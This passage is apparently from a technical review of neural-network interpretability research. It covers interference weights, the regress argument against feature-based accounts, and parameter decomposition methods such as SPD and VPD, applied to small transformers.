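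The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and so about 16.8 million direct connections from an input token to an output token. All of them pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions, so about 2.1 million numbers determine their strengths (4,096 × 256 for the inputs and the same for the outputs). Training therefore can't set each connection separately, and strengthening a useful one changes others. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

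The model can still predict well because several contributions add up. When it completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", none of the three main routes to the output scores "E" highest. The direct route scores " Mrs" highest, the attention route "ely" and the MLP route "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

To study the other connections as well, the team replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and calculated the weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. This turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. The team then used two measures to tell useful connections from interference:

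- Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities change when the connection is removed.
- Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when the connection is removed. It is negative for a harmful connection.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of strength put "T" and "E" at the top, followed by other plausible endings in capitals. Strength was not always misleading, since the strongest connections from a latent for Chinese text led to the beginnings of Chinese characters and were very helpful.

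In another case, the strongest positive inputs to a latent for new lines in computer code carried information about position in the text. They explained little about when the latent was active, because they almost cancelled the position information arriving through attention. The latent relied on attention to detect code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens kept it from responding to those tokens. Someone who looked only at the strongest positive connections would have described the wrong mechanism.

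Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with a total loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Almost all of the most effective connections were helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, so effectiveness alone can't separate the two. Measuring helpfulness directly would separate them, but doing that for every connection takes too much computation, even in this tiny model.

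Interference weights have real effects, such as "IN" raising the score of "utions". An accurate graph of everything that happens in the model would therefore include them, but a graph of the useful computation it has learned would not. Removing them didn't produce a simple graph, however. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections were helpful on average. Keeping only those whose helpfulness was statistically significant would still leave tens of millions to interpret, in a model with fewer than three million weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that the main problem is describing the model in terms of tokens and transcoder latents, and that far more connections could be discarded with better units.

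## A small language model taken apart by its weights

Researchers can also look for better units in a network's weights. Activations are the results of the steps that the weights carry out, and a network may be able to do something that none of its activations represents.

### Knowing how a knight moves

Lewis Smith takes this last idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can model something without storing an explicit representation of it, such as a value in a spreadsheet cell. Its knowledge can also be tacit, which means that it behaves in the right way without storing a rule for doing so.

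Smith's example is a program that has to choose a legal move for a knight in chess. The program probably has an internal picture of the board, but that only moves the problem from the real board to the internal one. If the program then looks up an explicit rule for how knights move, another part still has to apply the rule. This regress has to end at a part that produces knight moves without looking up a rule.

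A weight matrix could encode the rule for how knights move. Suppose it has one input for each square the knight might stand on and one output for each square it might reach, with a weight of 1 for every legal move and 0 elsewhere. A knight on b1 then activates the outputs for a3, c3 and d2. The rule is the same in every position, so no activation varies with it, and an SAE has nothing from which to learn a latent for "how knights move".

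The regress also affects features for concepts. Smith asks how far "with an Arabic feature" explains how a network recognises Arabic. That answer describes the form of the result but not how the network reaches it. A feature that checks for Arabic letters could have the same label as one that depends on grammar, even though the network would compute them very differently. In a harder case, the chess system AlphaZero might prefer one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep. The choice would appear as a variable, but the reasons for it might be found only in the whole search. Smith suggests that circuits may come first, with features as an occasional by-product.

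In a later review of his essay, Smith concluded that he had been too cautious and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He thought the regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis in which every feature has a human-readable meaning. He found it more defensible to treat directions as the network's internal format, whatever they mean, but he doubted that too. He still considered SAEs useful for exploration and approximation.

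The regress argument shows that a list of features can't be a complete account of a network, because the network also has to compute each feature and act on it. It doesn't show that the features are unreal. A network could pass an "Arabic" variable from one tacit step to the next, and both the variable and the steps would be real units. But a researcher who wants a complete account needs a way to find the steps.

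### Writing a matrix as a sum

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find them. A weight matrix W turns an activation x into Wx. The method writes W as a sum of simpler matrices called subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far x points along a direction v and outputs that amount of another direction u, giving (v·x)u. Several subcomponents that work together, possibly in different layers, make up one parameter component. The sum can have more terms than W has rows or columns, so it can represent mechanisms in superposition.

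Infinitely many sums give the same W, so the method needs further conditions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, set three:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Each component is simple, which means that it involves few matrices and has a low rank.

They test whether the network needs a subcomponent by removing it. A small additional network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, the researchers multiply the subcomponent by

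m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it may be on, off or anywhere in between, and the network's output has to stay the same in every case. A penalty pushes all the importances down, so a subcomponent keeps a high one only if the output suffers without it.

An older version of the method stored each component as a vector as large as the whole network. It also required researchers to choose in advance how many components an input would use.

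The stochastic version can recover a known decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Each column of that network's weight matrix maps one feature into those two dimensions, and the network uses a column only when its feature is present. The method started with 20 subcomponents and shrank 15 of them to almost nothing. The other five matched the five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and 99.3% of the correct length.

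In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers. They trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token that had followed it. The model must first record which token follows the marker and then retrieve that token. The decomposition recovered both steps, using one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and eleven in the sixth, which has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

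They also decomposed GPT-2 Small on only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. One subcomponent was active only on "Woods", and suppressing its directions made "golf" much less likely. But Christensen and Smith acknowledge that the right answer is hard to establish even for a toy transformer. As with the edits that made a model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, the effect on "golf" doesn't prove that GPT-2 stores the fact in that subcomponent.

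### Ten thousand subcomponents

In May 2026, Goodfire published a decomposition of a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. The team split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were still in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

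The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), applies a stricter test to subcomponents that the model supposedly doesn't need. Besides removing them at random, it searches for the combination of full and partial removals that does the most damage. Combinations matter because two subcomponents may cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to a quantity and the other subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result. VPD therefore counts both as needed.

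The stricter test also rules out a lookup table that matches the model perfectly without explaining anything. Someone could build such a table by inventing a separate component for each training text, making it give the right output on that text, and marking it as unneeded on all the others. VPD's test can switch on all the supposedly unneeded components at once, and their combined output would ruin the prediction.

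The team also added a new complexity penalty, because a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. If both mechanisms write along the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports signs of such mixtures in some decompositions, where a subcomponent had one function for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The new penalty favours separating the mechanisms because it rises slightly faster than the number of inputs on which the model needs a subcomponent. The team is not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

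The next table shows how well the model predicts text when the subcomponents replace its weights. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original weights) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
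| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The needed subcomponents alone predict no better than the original model did after 12% of its training, even though the increase in loss looks small. The corresponding figure was 10% when an SAE with 16 million latents replaced the activations of just one layer of GPT-4. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on how efficiently each model used its compute.

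The results of the adversarial test are worse. The KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. Some sets of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore matter a great deal, and longer searches find more damaging ones.

The team expects to improve on this but doesn't want complete robustness, because an adversary could combine small amounts of interference from many unused mechanisms until they changed the output, and even a good decomposition would then fail. The team has no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggests considering which removals researchers would realistically want to make. The list of subcomponents judged necessary on an input therefore depends partly on how hard someone has looked for a counterexample.

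Goodfire also trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLPs at once. For the same number of active units, VPD did less damage to the model's predictions under all three of the team's ways of counting units. VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to preserve the model's output, while standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's activations. When the team gave both methods the same objectives, VPD was no longer better overall, but it did better on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

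To compare readability, the team asked a language model to pick out the one passage in a set that didn't activate a given unit. VPD subcomponents did about as well on this test as standard transcoder latents, provided the team ignored importances below 0.1. The argument for VPD's subcomponents therefore has to be based on how the model uses them.

### "It is", "there is" and a princess

VPD can also decompose attention layers, which have been difficult for activation-based methods. In an attention layer, each token produces a query and a key, and it copies information from earlier tokens whose keys match its query. Several heads do this in parallel. Researchers usually study heads one at a time, but most of VPD's subcomponents in this model's second attention layer span several heads.

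One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in that layer together make each token attend to the tokens just before it. Removing their interaction destroys this attention in every head where it was strong or moderate. The model needs the query subcomponent on 97% of tokens and the key subcomponent on almost 100%. A method that looks for rarely active units would tend to miss such a pair. Bushnaq had the same worry about the variables in the animal-drawing network.

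Another query subcomponent is strongly active on verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". But it affects the model's output mainly when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", and usually not in "she is". Two attention-key subcomponents explain the difference, one responding to "it" and the other mainly to "there". The query subcomponent has little effect unless one of them is active. A label based on activity alone would be "linking verbs", which is broader than the subcomponent's role. This illustrates Smith's claim that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. The detector is crude and often connects a verb with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

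The team then followed information through all four layers. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The strongest route to this answer carries information about gender from "princess" to the next token through attention in the last layer. Another route starts from "lost" and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely. One subcomponent in the first route is hard to name because it is active on female names but also in scientific text.

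The team looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her" and found six, which lie almost exactly on these two routes. With only these six, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the original model. But when an adversary partly restores the others, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out most of what decides between "her" and other words in the real model. A set of 150 subcomponents withstands the adversary much better, though the probability still falls to 0.443. The team did not try to explain all 150.

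A small circuit graph that reproduces a model's answer can look like a complete explanation because researchers have turned off everything that would compete with it. The team thinks this problem affects much of the earlier work that finds circuits by switching off parts of a model. Its own graphs are incomplete in another way, because they record how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

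### Why weights should resist splitting

Parameter decomposition is meant to prevent feature splitting. If a layer passes every point in a plane through unchanged, as a network might do with the weekday circle, a transcoder could split that operation among more and more latents, each covering a narrower range of directions.

Six subcomponents d₁d₁ᵀ to d₆d₆ᵀ, with directions 30 degrees apart, add up to three times the original matrix. On an input along d₁, the first subcomponent alone gives the correct output, but all six together give an output three times too large. Dividing all six by three corrects the total, but the first subcomponent then supplies only a third of the output, and the layer needs five of the six for this input. Two perpendicular subcomponents would do the same job with at most two active, so splitting the matrix into six has no advantage.

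Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the pentagon network an extra layer that passes its input through unchanged. Their method split the new layer into two subcomponents and left the other available subcomponents unused. The result still depends on the method's settings, as another toy network shows. That network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, and the method correctly treated its output matrix as a single unit of rank 50. But when the penalty on importance was too strong, the method split the matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function. The reconstruction also became much worse, which would have warned a researcher of the problem.

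For the language model, Goodfire varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in the main decomposition. The number in use stayed about the same, as did sparsity and reconstruction quality. The team reports the same pattern for every other model it has decomposed. Transcoders, by contrast, used more latents when the team increased their dictionary size from about 4,000 to 32,000. VPD therefore seems to avoid the growth typical of splitting.

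The subcomponents can differ between runs even when their number is stable. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that decompositions of this model with different random seeds matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the write directions and 0.51 for the read directions, below the usual threshold of 0.7 for matching SAE latents.

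Some of this may have a harmless explanation. A mechanism of rank two or more can be divided along any set of axes, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found for regions of GPT-2's activation space, so different runs could split the same mechanism into different pieces. Grouping the subcomponents into full components would help check this, but Goodfire rarely used its grouping method and didn't tune it carefully. The argument against splitting also assumes that unneeded subcomponents can be turned on in any combination, but a long enough search finds exceptions in this decomposition.

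### Taking out the part that handles CSS

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey recover only the subcomponents that process chosen inputs. They put the rest of each matrix into one large remainder. On the chosen inputs, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output while an adversary removes any amount of the remainder. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on. Training includes ordinary text because the chosen inputs alone don't constrain what the subcomponents do in directions that those inputs never use.

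They applied this to Goodfire's model using only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents with about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model made from these alone behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on other code and on English, where it tended to repeat "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

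Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested whether they could rewire a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the token table. Python programmers often write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had learned both abbreviations. They chose two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, then swapped the write directions within each pair and rescaled them. The model then continued "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

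The subcomponents weren't trained for this exchange, so its success is strong evidence that they read and write these associations separately. It meets the last of Shi and colleagues' six levels, which requires correctly predicting the result of an intervention that wasn't used to fit the account. The researchers also tried no other pairs, so these two weren't selected from a larger set of attempts. However, short memorised phrases are an easy case, and the method could miss a mechanism if the model has another that does the same job. The subcomponents also capture only what the chosen inputs reveal, so they may differ from those found by a full decomposition.

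Goodfire changed the write direction of one subcomponent to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects, even though Goodfire had picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to be dedicated to emoticons.

### Are weights any easier to read?

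A simpler approach is to interpret each weight separately. In July 2026, researchers reported removing individual weights from transformers and using a language model to write a short description of the inputs on which each removal changed the predictions. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its description also held on new text. By this test, 12% to 31% of weights were interpretable in transformers built to be sparse, and the share was lower in ordinary dense ones.

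Such a description is based on a weight's effects on the output, which makes it better in that respect than a label based on a latent's activity. But it identifies only when the weight matters, not what the weight does in those cases. The weight could also be a small part of a mechanism spread over hundreds of other weights. Even in the sparse models, more than two thirds of weights had no adequate short description.

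VPD's subcomponents may also be much harder to read in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) compares VPD with a rival method, which ties each weight component to one feature of the activations. A language model had to identify the odd one out among five passages, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time:

| Model | VPD | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% |
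| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

The researchers also removed the components with the largest estimated effect on a chosen SAE latent. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the rival method's components concentrated the change on that latent 6.7 times as much as removing randomly chosen ones, while removing VPD's components did no better than random.

These results count against VPD as a practical tool for large models, at least in its current form, but they are weaker evidence about whether it finds real mechanisms. The rival method's developers ran the comparison on one matrix from each model, whereas Goodfire decomposed all of its model's attention and MLP matrices together. Both tests also reward components that match something readable in the activations, so a loop counter would fail them.

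The rival method has the opposite weakness. If its activation features are combinations or fragments, its weight components will tend to be too. It also no longer requires that unneeded components can be active in any combination, because this requirement had mixed or negative effects in the researchers' tests. But the requirement was the main reason to expect weight components not to split.

### What counts as a mechanism?

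As of July 2026, Goodfire's model was still the largest that anyone had fully decomposed in this way, and it is tiny by current standards. Further engineering may reduce the compute needed, but a decomposition of any size would still have other difficulties.

One limitation is that whether a subcomponent counts as "needed" depends on the inputs researchers test it on. If no text in the data triggers a mechanism, its weights are still included in the sum of subcomponents, but nothing in the training separates them from the rest. This limits what a decomposition can reveal about a model's behaviour in rare situations, even though it starts from all of the weights.

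The units VPD finds may also depend on how simplicity is measured, just as the latents an SAE finds depend on its sparsity penalty. Goodfire's team wants the shortest description of the model's computation, but it uses VPD to find a short description of the weights in use. The team describes rank and frequency of use as stand-ins and says it lacks a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

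Bushnaq and colleagues hoped that parameter decomposition would help with the old problem of defining a "feature" by using the idea of a mechanism instead. They count a set of components as mechanisms if they add up to the network's weights, if each input needs few of them and if they are simple. Removing components directly tests what the network uses, which an SAE's loss does not. In this respect, mechanisms are closer to computational primitives than SAE features are.

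But the conditions can conflict, and researchers have to decide how much weight to give each one. The result can also depend heavily on the method. In the toy network with 50 neurons, the older version of parameter decomposition divided the network's output matrix into 100 components, one for each function, while the stochastic version found a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues trust the newer result because it reproduces the network's computation more cleanly, but even in a network this small, they did not know beforehand which answer was right. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds in a footnote that for language models, one would first have to accept that such "ground truth" mechanisms exist.
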